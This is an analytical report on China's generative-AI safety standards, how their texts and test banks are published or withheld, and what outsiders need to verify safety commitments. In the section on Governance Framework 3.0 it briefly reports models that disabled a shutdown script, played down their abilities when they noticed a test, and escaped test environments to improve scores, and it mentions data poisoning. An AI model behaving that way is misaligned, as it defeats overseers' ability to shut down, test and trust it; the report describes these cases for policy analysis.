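# Unpublished technical standards and the verification of foreign AI safety commitments

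## Chinese AI safety standards and the commitments that rest on them

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements, tests or definitions for a product, process or service. Standards let a buyer rely on a short statement, such as that a child's car seat meets a particular standard, without inspecting the factory, because anyone who doubts the statement can obtain the standard and run the tests. Governments and companies now make similar statements about artificial intelligence (AI). A state or developer makes a safety commitment when it says publicly that its AI systems will meet some safety requirement. If the commitment refers to a standard, most of its content is in the standard's text, which is a problem when outsiders cannot read that text. The clearest case is China, where some national standards for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) reached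 foreign researchers months late or not at all.

Chinese rules on generative AI show how a standard differs from a law. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services. The measures are binding but broad, and *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) explains that companies needed more detailed guidance on how to follow them. TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, including most of those on AI safety, issued that guidance in early 2024 as TC260-003. The document required providers, for example, to suspend service to a user who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

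A voluntary pledge is a promise that a company or government makes in public, often in a page or two with no test attached, and whoever breaks it risks little beyond embarrassment. A company's own safety policy can be very detailed, but the company may rewrite it. A standard is written by a committee and binds a company only once a law cites it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a regulator asks for it.

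### Who issues what

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issues the country's national standards. Mandatory standards carry the code GB (*guobiao*, "national standard"), and voluntary ones carry GB/T. TC260 is formally a committee of the SAC, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). So the regulator that oversees generative AI services also helps write the standards for them.

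TC260 also publishes documents in its own name, numbered TC260 rather than GB/T. According to Geopolitechs, these often serve as preparation for a national standard, or as "quasi-standards" while none exists. TC260-003 was one such document, and the practice guidelines on AI emergency response that TC260 released in September 2025 seem to be another. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* described the guidelines as a scheme for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents.

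Ministries also issue industry standards, such as YD/T 7173-2026 on AI risk management, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approved in July 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology drafted it with 22 universities, institutes and companies. The business journalist 宋 (2026) reported in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* that developers must sort the risks they identify into four grades and set up a model audit that independently verifies how a system runs and what it produces.

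China has far more AI standards than official translations of them. *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT issued jointly with the CAC, the SAC and the state planning commission, lists "safety and governance" as one of seven families of AI standards, alongside others such as chips, data and robots. The four bodies wanted more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that an MIIT vice minister put the total at nearly 200 "key standards" in August 2026. 付's *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026) reports that the first 15 national AI standards in foreign-language editions came out only in November 2026, with 78 national standards being translated into 12 languages. The two officials were probably counting different sets of documents, so the figures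 don't give a translation rate. They do suggest that a foreigner who reads no Chinese has had little official text to work from.

### From proposal to entry into force

The national standard that grew out of TC260-003 shows how a draft reaches public comment. Work began in June 2023, when a drafting group started to study the technology and the industry's needs. In August and September the group took a preliminary draft to a TC260 working group on big data security, and then to the expert meeting that reviews proposals for new national cybersecurity standards. TC260-003 came out the following spring, while the standard was still being drafted. On 11 May 2024 a second working group, on new technology, approved the draft for public comment. The drafters made their final changes, and TC260 posted the text later that month for comment until 22 July.

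After the comment period, the drafters revise the text and the SAC issues the final version under a GB/T number. The standard takes effect later, which gives companies time to adapt. For the industry standard on risk management, the gap was about three months, from approval in July 2026 to entry into force on 1 November.

Outsiders can read a draft at the comment stage, but this standard's history shows why a draft is not a reliable substitute for the final text. TC260-003 required providers who built on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) to make sure that the model was on the regulator's register. The May 2024 draft dropped this requirement, which opened the way to foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3. It also replaced the limits of three and five harmful inputs with a requirement that each provider set and publish its own limit. Both changes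 came within three months, and changes of the same size could follow between a draft and the final text.

### How a recommendation comes to bind

GB/T standards are formally voluntary and TC260 technical documents rank below them, but the regulator's registration procedure gives both force in practice. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk from late 2024, Ng, a researcher at the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, explained that providers must register generative AI services with the authorities, that registration requires a safety self-assessment, and that the requirements for this assessment largely followed TC260-003. A company that wanted to launch a service therefore worked through the document even though it was formally voluntary. TC260 said openly that the draft national standard could both guide companies in their assessments and "serve as a reference for relevant authorities".

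According to Geopolitechs, the foundation model restriction disappeared after Chinese companies and experts questioned it extensively. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, because companies don't usually contest advice they are free to ignore.

Filing has since become routine. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to 央视网's *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a notice on the state broadcaster's website. Applications that simply call an already filed model need only register with a local CAC office, and 955 had done so. A developer on either list can truthfully say that it has been through the official process. But the totals only count accepted services, and readers can't look up any test results behind them. Applications in the second group also rely on another company's assessment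 of the underlying model.

Standards matter this much partly because China has been slow to write a general AI law. The government announced plans for one in 2023, but Ng reported that a senior official of the national legislature later seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules and local trials. *AI Safety in China #23* identified the same approach in 2025, when legislators added AI provisions to an existing law.

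### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese titles of these documents use the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, meaning protection from accidental harm, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm, according to a translators' note in the English edition of the 2024 guidelines from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The translators choose between the two words case by case, and English usage is inconsistent. Their edition labels the same family of standards "safety and governance" in one diagram and "security and governance" in the next. Geopolitechs used "safety" in the headline of an article about a standard whose English title has "security". TC260's own English name for its main policy document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, but the law firm Haynes Boone titled its piece on the document *China Publishes the AI Security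 Governance Framework*.

An AI researcher in London or San Francisco who hears "AI safety standard" is likely to think of models that deceive their testers, help someone build a weapon or slip out of human control. A Chinese *anquan* standard may cover those risks, but it may equally cover hacked servers, leaked personal data or forbidden political content. Regulators have so far focused mostly on the second group. Ng summed up the focus of the binding rules as social stability and data security, while Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver.

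TC260-003 suggests that providers watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse in biological or chemical weapons, but Ng found no concrete tests for any of these. The first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not specify the long-term risks at all, so a service could have met it in full without anyone checking whether the model could copy itself. A foreign listener who was told, truthfully, that the service met the AI safety standard would very likely have misunderstood what that meant.

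### The Governance Frameworks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a much more readable source for the aims behind the standards. TC260 has published a new version, with an official English text, every September since 2024 during China's national cybersecurity week.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* appeared on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose was to build consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers, and it sorted risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the main additions: a third class of "derivative" risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, and a scale of five risk levels from "low" to "extremely serious".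 An application's level depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Version 2.0 also went further than Version 1.0 on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, on loss of human control, and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work, and its data and technology centre helped draft the text along with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the regulator's official account. The main novelty is the attention to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which have their own appendix. The list of risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that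 played down their abilities once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of their test environment into real systems to get a better score. It adds that such behaviour calls the reliability of safety tests into question. The passage is frank for an official document, but the list includes no test for this behaviour and no result that would count as a failure.

None of the three versions is binding. In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow. The detail is to come from standards. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, lists completing the system of standards among the government's tasks under version 3.0.

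A foreign reader can treat a Framework as a preview of the topics of future standards, but not of their wording. A promise to guard against loss of control, for example, could become a demanding test or a line on a checklist. The English translations and the stated link to China's Global AI Governance Initiative might suggest that the Frameworks are mostly diplomacy, but Sheehan and Singer argue convincingly against this reading of version 2.0, for two reasons. First, TC260 launched the document at a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away. Second, standards do follow. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a map of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the autumn of 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 was already looking for organisations to help draft a standard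 on grading risks.

### "Our models meet the national standard"

If a Chinese developer, or an official speaking for the whole industry, tells a foreign audience that models meet a safety standard, a listener who has the standard can look up which risks it covers, how testers must probe for them and what score is good enough. For the purpose of checking such a commitment, a requirement is unpublished if its final text, the content of its tests or its pass mark is not lawfully available to outsiders at the time in question.

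Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster that assessment combines a company's own evaluation, third-party verification and spot checks by the regulator. A claim to meet the standard could rest on all three or on the company's own evaluation alone. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that compliance testing was still incomplete. Regular professional tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails were, he said, not yet in place. Observers abroad therefore cannot tell whether the authorities are keeping a test closed or nobody has written it yet.

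Version 3.0 makes a related complaint about closed AI models. According to the document, the company alone designs the safety mechanism, so the rules are opaque and outsiders can hardly audit them. An unpublished standard puts foreign observers in much the same position. If they can't read the standard, they can't tell what requirements a company claims to meet when it says "our models meet the national standard."

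## Which Chinese AI safety requirements are unpublished, and what can be reconstructed

On 25 April 2025 the SAC issued three voluntary national standards for generative AI, which all took effect on 1 November. GB/T 45654 is based on TC260-003 and sets basic safety requirements for AI services. GB/T 45652 covers training data. GB/T 45674 covers data annotation, in which people or software label examples or write model answers for an AI system to learn from. A Chinese developer that claims to meet "the national standard" could mean any of the three, and some of these texts have been much harder for outsiders to obtain than others.

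A requirement can be out of an outsider's reach for four reasons. The authorities may publish the text late. Readers may have to buy it or find it through an intermediary. A law may forbid its release. Or the text may be public while the test questions and keyword lists that go with it stay in company files. An outsider can wait for a late text or buy one that is for sale, but cannot get a company's private test questions in either way.

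### Late publication: GB/T 45654

TC260 uploaded GB/T 45654 to its website on 30 June 2025, 66 days after the standard was issued. The upload date comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English edition by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Companies could have adopted the standard during those 66 days, because the State Administration for Market Regulation's general rules on national standards, *国家标准管理办法* (2022), let companies follow a new standard before it takes effect. If a company had announced its compliance in that period, outsiders would have had no official text to check the claim against.

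The practical harm was probably small, because anyone who read Chinese had four months with the official text before the standard took effect. With some effort, they could have found it sooner, because in May 2025 MLex, a news service that covers regulation, attached a copy of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) to its reporting.

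People who rely on English waited much longer, mostly for a translation. CSET's translation of GB/T 45654 is dated 28 May 2026, 13 months after the standard was issued and nearly seven months after it took effect. The Chinese authorities account for about two of those 13 months, the time between issuing the standard and uploading it. The translation followed almost eleven months after the upload, whereas CSET had translated TC260-003 within five weeks in 2024.

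### Access through intermediaries: GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674

In a review of its translations of Chinese AI standards as of 19 December 2025, CSET (2025) reported that it had not seen a publicly available full text of the final version of either of the other two standards. Both had been issued almost eight months earlier and had been in force for seven weeks. CSET called this "a step backward in transparency" and wrote that China's standards body often held back the full text of new generative AI standards for months. The record from 2024 supports the comparison, since TC260 posted TC260-003 in full that year, along with drafts of all three national standards.

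CSET was looking for public copies, however, and complete copies of both texts did exist, attached to an MLex report from May 2025. MLex's copy of GB/T 45652, whose official English title is *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), runs from the cover to the list of references and includes every section in the table of contents. Its copy of GB/T 45674, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is also complete, including both appendices. The files are electronically time-stamped 21 May and 14 May 2025, so somebody had both texts in official form within four weeks of their issue.

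The news-service copies of GB/T 45674 and GB/T 45652 could be fakes or earlier versions, but their references to GB/T 45654 match its official text. The MLex copy of GB/T 45674 takes three definitions from sections 3.5 to 3.7 of GB/T 45654, and the definitions are in those sections in the version TC260 uploaded nearly seven weeks after the date on the file. The copy of GB/T 45652 refers to 29 risks in the first four parts of GB/T 45654's risk list, and the official version also has 29 there. These matches make it very likely that the copies are authentic, but they are not proof, because someone working from the 2024 drafts might have got some of these details right.

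The texts also seem to be for sale. In March 2026 the vendor ChineseStandard.net listed *GB/T 45652-2025* and *GB/T 45674-2025* in English for US$459 each. On both pages the vendor promises a download in nine seconds, but also gives a delivery time of four days and the note "Need to translate". The preview button offers only "a similar PDF". The listings are therefore weak evidence that the texts can be bought. The vendor evidently expected to get the Chinese text, but it probably had no English version to send.

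These two standards are borderline cases if "unpublished" means that an outsider cannot lawfully read them. CSET could not find a free official copy of either, but a foreign government or a large AI company could easily afford to buy them and have its own staff translate the Chinese. The lack of a free official copy matters more for public argument. A researcher who accuses a developer of breaking a clause in GB/T 45652 needs a text that readers can consult and that the developer can't dismiss as unofficial. CSET's finding is current only to 19 December 2025, and it is unclear whether the authorities have posted either text since.

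### What Chinese law requires

The delays could be legal because Chinese law treats mandatory and recommended standards differently. Article 17 of the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) gives the public free access to the text of mandatory standards, but the state only "promotes" free access to recommended standards.

The detailed rules add another difference, a publication deadline that applies only to mandatory standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020) gives the SAC 20 days after the date of issue to post the full text of a mandatory standard online for free. Recommended standards fall under the general rules from 2022. Article 34 of those rules requires the SAC to publish the texts of national standards on its online platform "in accordance with relevant provisions", but sets no deadline. GB/T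 45654 is a recommended standard. If it had been mandatory, the SAC would have had to post it by 15 May 2025, and the upload on 30 June would have been more than six weeks late.

Under the general rules, if the SAC issues an official interpretation of a national standard, it must post the interpretation within 20 days, even if the standard is only a recommended one. So in theory, the public could have a right to prompt notice of how to interpret a clause in GB/T 45652 before it could read the clause itself.

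Two exceptions, copyright and state secrecy, could justify withholding a text. The body that issues a national standard owns the copyright in it and its translations, and a Chinese standard based on an international one must also respect the international organisation's copyright policy. Article 50 of the rules on mandatory standards requires anyone whose drafting work involves state secrets to follow the secrecy regulations. The article covers only the drafting stage and does not specify what happens to the 20-day deadline afterwards. The general rules have no such article, although China's secrecy laws presumably apply anyway.

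The Chinese authorities are not known to withhold any AI safety standard on either ground. This is limited evidence, because a standard that was secret from the start might not appear in any public catalogue. But GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674 don't look like secret documents. TC260 posted drafts of both for comment, and the SAC published their numbers and titles. The foreword to GB/T 45652 lists 28 drafting organisations, including companies in the Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi groups, so hundreds of people in private firms have probably seen the text. International copyright is also an unlikely reason for withholding the two standards, since neither foreword mentions an international standard as a source.

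No official reason for the delay is known. The most likely explanation may be routine publishing practice. The SAC commissions a publishing house to print national standards, so a paper edition could have been on sale in China while the website had nothing. Slow release also affects standards unrelated to AI safety. SESEC's *Foreign Language Versions of 2613 Chinese National Standards Now Free to Access* (2026) reports that the SAC approved English versions of 85 national standards in January 2026, and that some may not appear online yet because they are still under final review. This doesn't rule out a deliberate choice to hold back the AI standards, but the available evidence can be explained without one.

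The law also requires companies to announce the numbers and titles of the standards they follow (Article 27), and makes them liable in civil law if a product or service falls short of a standard they have announced (Article 36). An outsider can therefore reasonably ask a Chinese developer which standard it follows. A developer that names GB/T 45652 has made a much firmer commitment than one that refers to "national requirements", even if the outsider has not yet found a copy of the standard.

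### Private test questions under a public text

GB/T 45654 is now public, but it does not include the questions used to decide whether a service meets it. Under the reference methods in its second appendix, each provider assembles its own library of forbidden or sensitive keywords and three banks of questions, one for testing what the model generates, one of questions it should refuse, and one of questions it should answer. The standard sets the size and coverage of each collection but does not list the contents.

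The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries. Each of the eight risks under "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. The main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of these 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, which include copyright infringement and unreliable medical information. The two refusal banks need at least 500 questions each. Providers must update the keyword library weekly and all the question banks monthly.

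The required 50 questions for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of 14 risks account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so a provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. The keyword minimums come to 2,500, which leaves three quarters of the library to the provider's discretion. A company could fill the rest of its question bank with subjects its model handles well and still follow the method. It also writes its own rules for deciding whether an answer is risky. Two companies that both report reaching the pass mark of 90% safe answers may have used different questions and different graders, so their results aren't comparable.

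Each provider may have its own test, and a test from last spring is already out of date, so there is no single secret test for outsiders to find. Regulators may also have their own question banks for spot checks, which outsiders couldn't see either.

The closest things to published test questions are the sample prompts in an appendix to GB/T 45674. Each prompt comes with a good and a bad answer, and for bad answers on safety the appendix cites the clause of GB/T 45654 that they violate. One prompt asks how to download pirated software. The good answer declines and suggests legal alternatives, while the bad one points out how much money piracy saves and offers download addresses, which counts as infringing intellectual property. Another prompt asks whether the model knows how to build a perpetual motion machine. The bad answer sets out the design steps, and it fails because it contradicts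 basic science. These examples show how an assessor is supposed to reason, but they are very mild. None of them concerns politics, although GB/T 45654 requires more keywords per risk in that area than in any other.

The list of 31 risks and the minimum numbers of questions are public, so an outsider can write a question bank that meets the standard's description. It would be a substitute for a provider's own questions, which an outsider can't recover.

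### From draft to final text: GB/T 45652

For most of 2025, a foreign researcher trying to learn what GB/T 45652 required had to rely on the draft that TC260 posted on 3 April 2024. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025) is an English edition of that draft. Comparing it with the complete final text from MLex shows how much of the final standard a careful reader could have worked out from the draft.

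It would have given them the most important numbers. In both versions, assessors draw at least 4,000 items at random from the training data for people to check, and use software to check at least 10% of the data. At least 96% of the items in the manual check and 98% of those in the automatic check must be free of risky content. Both versions also require developers to record where their data came from, use several sources for each type of data, and have a legal basis, normally consent, for using personal information.

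Most of the rest of the text grew between the draft and the final version. The general requirements went from five clauses to fifteen. The new duties include having a policy for deleting data, separating training data into traceable batches, and assessing whether the data are truthful. The final text also requires assessors to examine at least 1,000 samples after pre-processing (the cleaning and sorting before training), up from 100 in the draft.

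The rules on collecting data became stricter too. The draft set no limit on how much harmful material a source could contain, but under the final text developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Each source must also supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Developers must respect open-source licences and may not collect data whose owners have clearly forbidden it. A developer that trains on foreign data must include a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch, which the draft did not require.

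The pass rule changed in the other direction. The draft had 24 expected results, and an assessor had to confirm all of them. The final text has 50, but ten are optional. One of the optional items concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data to corrupt the model. The draft named poisoning as a risk but required no check for it. The final text describes two forms of the attack, one that makes the model worse overall and one that makes it give wrong answers to particular inputs. It recommends that developers screen for both, but a developer can skip the screening and still pass. A developer can also pass without removing names and other identifying details from personal information, or without checking whether the data used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data to adapt a model to a task) conflict with human values. An outsider therefore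 can't infer from a model's compliance with GB/T 45652 that anyone screened its training data for poisoning.

The new clause of most interest to outsiders requires developers who fine-tune a model in several rounds to record and publish when they changed the fine-tuning data and what they changed. A foreign observer could look for this information without access to the company. But in the matching test, the assessor only checks that a record exists, so a company could publish nothing and still pass its assessment.

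The final text of GB/T 45652 omits some parts of the draft, and two of these omissions could mislead a reader who had only the draft. The draft required labelled fine-tuning data to meet the annotation standard, GB/T 45674. The final text doesn't, so compliance with GB/T 45652 no longer implies compliance with GB/T 45674. The draft also had a binding appendix on keyword libraries, with the same minimum of 10,000 entries. The final text drops the appendix, and the minimum now appears only in the reference methods of GB/T 45654. The final text also drops the draft's list of 29 risks and refers to the list in GB/T 45654 instead.

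Because the three standards overlap so much, a reader in the summer of 2025 did not have to rely on the old draft alone. The official text of GB/T 45654 was available from 30 June, and it contains many of the rules that the SAC had added to GB/T 45652. The table shows which changes a reader could have found in that text.

| Subject | Draft of GB/T 45652, April 2024 | Final GB/T 45652, April 2025 | Also in the public GB/T 45654? |
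|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in a data source | No limit | At most 5% | Yes |
| Foreign training data | No rule | Must be mixed with domestic data | Yes |
| Risky content before training | Identify, record and filter | Filter all data and remove it | Yes |
| Data whose owners forbid collection | No rule | Off limits | Yes |
| Smallest share per source | No figure | 1% of the data of that type | No |
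| Poisoned data | Named as a risk only | Screening recommended, optional in the test | No |
| AI-generated data used for fine-tuning | Record its origin and filter risky content | Also assess it for false information | No |
| History of fine-tuning data | No rule | Record and publish | No |

A reader with both documents could therefore have worked out most of the rules on collecting and filtering pre-training data, but would have missed much of what is new on data security and fine-tuning. They also could not have known which tests were optional. The draft conveyed the subject and the main pass marks well, but it was a poor guide to what a developer had to do to pass.

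### What happened to the frontier risks

GB/T 45654 shows that a draft can also correctly indicate what the final standard will omit. The May 2024 draft dropped the long-term risks that TC260-003 had mentioned, and the final text did not restore them, even though TC260 discussed such dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework a few months after the draft. Neither the final standard's requirements nor its list of 31 risks mentions deception by a model, self-replication or weapons of mass destruction.

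Two other changes in the draft, on harmful inputs and on registered foundation models, also remained in the final text. CSET noted that the final text was otherwise much more detailed than the draft, for instance on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data. As with GB/T 45652, the drafters kept the outline and added a great deal of procedure.

Access to the three standards from 2025 therefore matters less than it might seem for the dangers that worry many foreign AI researchers. The standards contain no test of whether a model can escape control, so even complete copies would not show an outsider how a Chinese developer tests for this. Any developers that run such tests do so under some other document or on their own initiative.

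### Standards planned in 2026

Access to Chinese standards in general has improved since CSET's complaint. According to SESEC, on 14 April 2026 the SAC made foreign-language versions of 2,613 national standards free to read and download in 11 languages. Readers don't need an account, but they do need a plugin that controls copying. The collection covers 20 fields, including information technology, but the special translation projects SESEC lists are for Chinese exports such as heavy equipment, electric cars and batteries. The release is good evidence against the idea that China hides its standards as a matter of policy, but it doesn't show that the AI safety texts are in the collection.

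The public has no right to a free copy of the industry standard on AI risk management that MIIT approved in July 2026, because the Standardization Law classes all industry standards as recommended. Press reports give the standard's number, its drafters and an outline of its contents, but not how a developer passes the model audit. The public will also have no right to a free copy of the standard on grading AI risks, for which TC260 sought drafters in September 2025, if it is issued as a recommended national standard (GB/T).

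A planned standard on AI agents should be easier to obtain. In a notice of 27 June 2026, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) commissioned 29 mandatory national standards, including "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". It is the only one of the 29 for which the SAC has ordered an English version. The CAC is responsible for the standard, and TC260 is to organise the work. The notice names China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre as drafters, and allows 18 months, until about the end of 2027.

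So far only the title, the schedule and these names are public. But because the standard will be mandatory, outsiders can expect much more disclosure than in 2025. The drafters must post the draft online for comment, normally for at least 60 days. If it departs from international standards and would significantly affect trade, China must also notify the other members of the World Trade Organization. The rules require every technical requirement in a mandatory standard to be verifiable, and the SAC must post the final text within 20 days of issue. The state secrets article could still limit disclosure, most obviously for agents that operate in government or military systems. If the SAC issues this standard and the text isn't online three weeks later, that will be a much clearer sign of deliberate secrecy than the delays of 2025 were.

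## What verifying a safety commitment requires

Access to a standard's text isn't enough to verify compliance with it. For example, GB/T 45654 is public, but a foreign reader still can't tell whether a particular Chinese chatbot meets it.

Verifying a safety commitment means gathering evidence, beyond the party's own word, that the party is keeping it. If the commitment refers to a standard, the evidence has to show what the standard requires, whom it binds, whether a given system meets it, and whether meeting it reduces the risk.

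### Four questions about a standard

Secrecy mainly makes it harder for outsiders to determine what the standard requires, and how much they can still do depends on which part is missing. If they lack only the pass mark, they can run the tests and rank models, but can't say which passed. If they lack only the test content, they can write questions that fit the description in the standard's text. Without the final text, they can learn which subjects to test only from drafts and related documents.

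Parties can still disagree about compliance when a standard is published. A report on arms control treaties by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2007) treats differing interpretations of treaty obligations and differing assessments of evidence as separate problems. Both can arise even when everyone has the treaty text. The rule in GB/T 45652 that developers mix foreign training data with a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data is open to the same kind of dispute.

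Outsiders can often tell whom a voluntary Chinese standard binds without seeing its text, because they can read the laws and registration procedures that give it force. To answer this question, they need the text mainly for its exemptions. A standard might cover services offered to the public but not models that a company uses only in-house, and outsiders can't tell without the clause on scope.

Checking whether a system meets a standard requires evidence about the system, however clear the public text is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how a "Verifier" could check a "Prover" who may be lying. The Verifier has to establish that the models, data and code the Prover declares have the required properties, and that the Prover isn't hiding others. A developer could submit a cautious version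 of its model for assessment and release a different one, or run a riskier one in a secret data centre. A Prover who wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so a set of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If the standard is public but nobody outside can examine the systems, the weakest part is the evidence about the systems.

Engineers separate the question of whether something complies with its requirements from the question of whether compliance reduces risk. In the glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, *verification* means confirming with objective evidence that something fulfils specified requirements, while the definition of *validation* refers to the requirements of a specific intended use. A bridge can match its blueprint exactly and still be too weak for the lorries that cross it. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for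 AI, noting that a Verifier might confirm that a model scores below some limit on a risk test and still need a separate analysis to find out whether the limit addresses the danger.

Outsiders can read a published standard to see which dangers it leaves out. For example, none of the 31 risks in GB/T 45654 concerns a model that deceives its testers, so compliance is no evidence against that danger. If a standard is unpublished, an outsider who tests a model and finds it safe can't tell whether the standard contributed to that result, and so has little reason to expect the same of the developer's next model.

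### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could accept these distinctions and still hold that outsiders are helpless until they have the text. The argument is short:

1. Verifying compliance means comparing conduct with a requirement.
2. Outsiders do not know the requirement.
3. So outsiders cannot verify compliance.

Standard usage and arms control practice both support the premise about comparison. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, includes a definition of verification as a set of activities that compares a system with its required characteristics. The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects*, a report by a panel of government experts, lists sixteen principles of verification in an annex. Slides by ISIS (2003), the Institute for Science and International Security, reproduce several of them. According to one, governments can judge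 whether a method of verifying an agreement is adequate only "within the context of that agreement". Someone who hasn't read the agreement doesn't have that context.

An outsider can check outcomes directly instead of making the comparison. If the worry is that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, the outsider can ask it to. The sceptic's whole argument about compliance still stands, but the test addresses safety, which is what most people wanted to know about in the first place. Later tests on real models show how much this approach can establish, but Baker and colleagues point out limits that hold for any test of a public product. It can't reveal systems that the developer keeps out of public view. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester from the prompts or the internet address and arrange for better answers. And behaviour alone doesn't reveal a model's history, such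 as whether a model that is easy to misuse had weak safeguards from the start or had them trained away later.

A bad result is also ambiguous without the text of the standard. If the model does explain how to make the nerve agent, either the developer has broken the standard or the standard never covered the subject. The outsider has learned something important about the model, but can't accuse the developer of breaking its word.

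The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that whoever wants the answer must do the comparing. Parents who buy a car seat don't run crash tests. They rely on an attester, a body that has seen the requirement or the evidence and vouches for the result. This would work even if no parent could read the requirement, provided that the attester is competent and has no stake in the answer. The sceptic's conclusion therefore doesn't follow as it stands, but there is still the problem of whether the attester can be trusted. A foreign government that distrusts a Chinese developer will probably not trust a Chinese laboratory either, unless it can check the laboratory's work.

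Outsiders can know part of a standard from its draft, so the premise that they don't know the requirement is also too strong. The draft of GB/T 45652, for example, already contained the main pass marks of the final version. But drafts can also miss whole subjects. According to CSET, the final version of TC260-003, released in February 2024, added a requirement to the October 2023 draft to assess the security of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software.

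An outsider who knows only part of a standard can refute a claim of compliance more easily than confirm it. If the outsider knows one clause for certain and finds that a developer violates it, that is enough to show the developer doesn't comply, whereas finding that the developer satisfies ten clauses doesn't rule out a violation of the others. An accusation based on a draft may be wrong, because the clause may have been removed from the final standard, as the rule on registered foundation models was, or made optional.

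The sceptic is therefore right about an outsider who has no text, usable draft or trustworthy attester. For everyone else, the conclusion depends on what counts as verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a modest standard, under which a verification mechanism gives one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules. Under the stricter UN principles, verification should provide "clear and convincing evidence" in good time. A draft and a few outcome tests can easily meet the modest standard but fall well short of the UN one.

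### How much a pass is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much confidence an outsider loses by not knowing what a standard requires. Suppose 60% of AI models are safe, and an honest attester reports that a model has passed the national standard. The standard might be strict, passing 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, or lax, passing 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones.

Out of 100 models, 60 are safe and 40 are unsafe. Under the strict standard, 54 safe models and 4 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 93% chance of being safe (54 of 58). Under the lax standard, 57 safe models and 32 unsafe ones pass, so the chance is 64% (57 of 89). An observer who thinks either standard is equally likely to have been used can pool the two cases, which gives a 76% chance (111 of 147).

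| What the observer believes about the standard | Models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a model that passed is safe |
|---|---|---|
| It is strict | 58 | 93% |
| It is lax | 89 | 64% |
| Strict and lax are equally likely | 73.5 on average | 76% |

The pass still raises the observer's confidence from 60% to 76%, so the sceptic's conclusion that nothing can be verified is too strong here. But a pass under a strict standard would justify a rise a little more than twice as large.

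The answer is 76%, lower than 79%, the midpoint between 93% and 64%, because the pass is also evidence about the standard. Models pass more often when the standard is lax, so a pass should lower the observer's confidence that the standard is strict from 50% to 39%.

The example also shows the value of asking an attester how strict the standard is. If the attester reports only that the model passed, the observer's confidence reaches 76%. If the attester has also read the standard and can credibly say that it is strict, confidence rises to 93%. Partial knowledge of the text also helps. If the observer judges from a draft that the standard is 80% likely to be strict, a pass brings confidence to 85%.

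Pass rates are also evidence of how strict a standard is. If nine out of ten models pass, the standard is about twelve times as likely to be lax as strict, assuming the observer's 60% figure is right. Chinese filing data can't be used for this calculation because they cover only accepted services.

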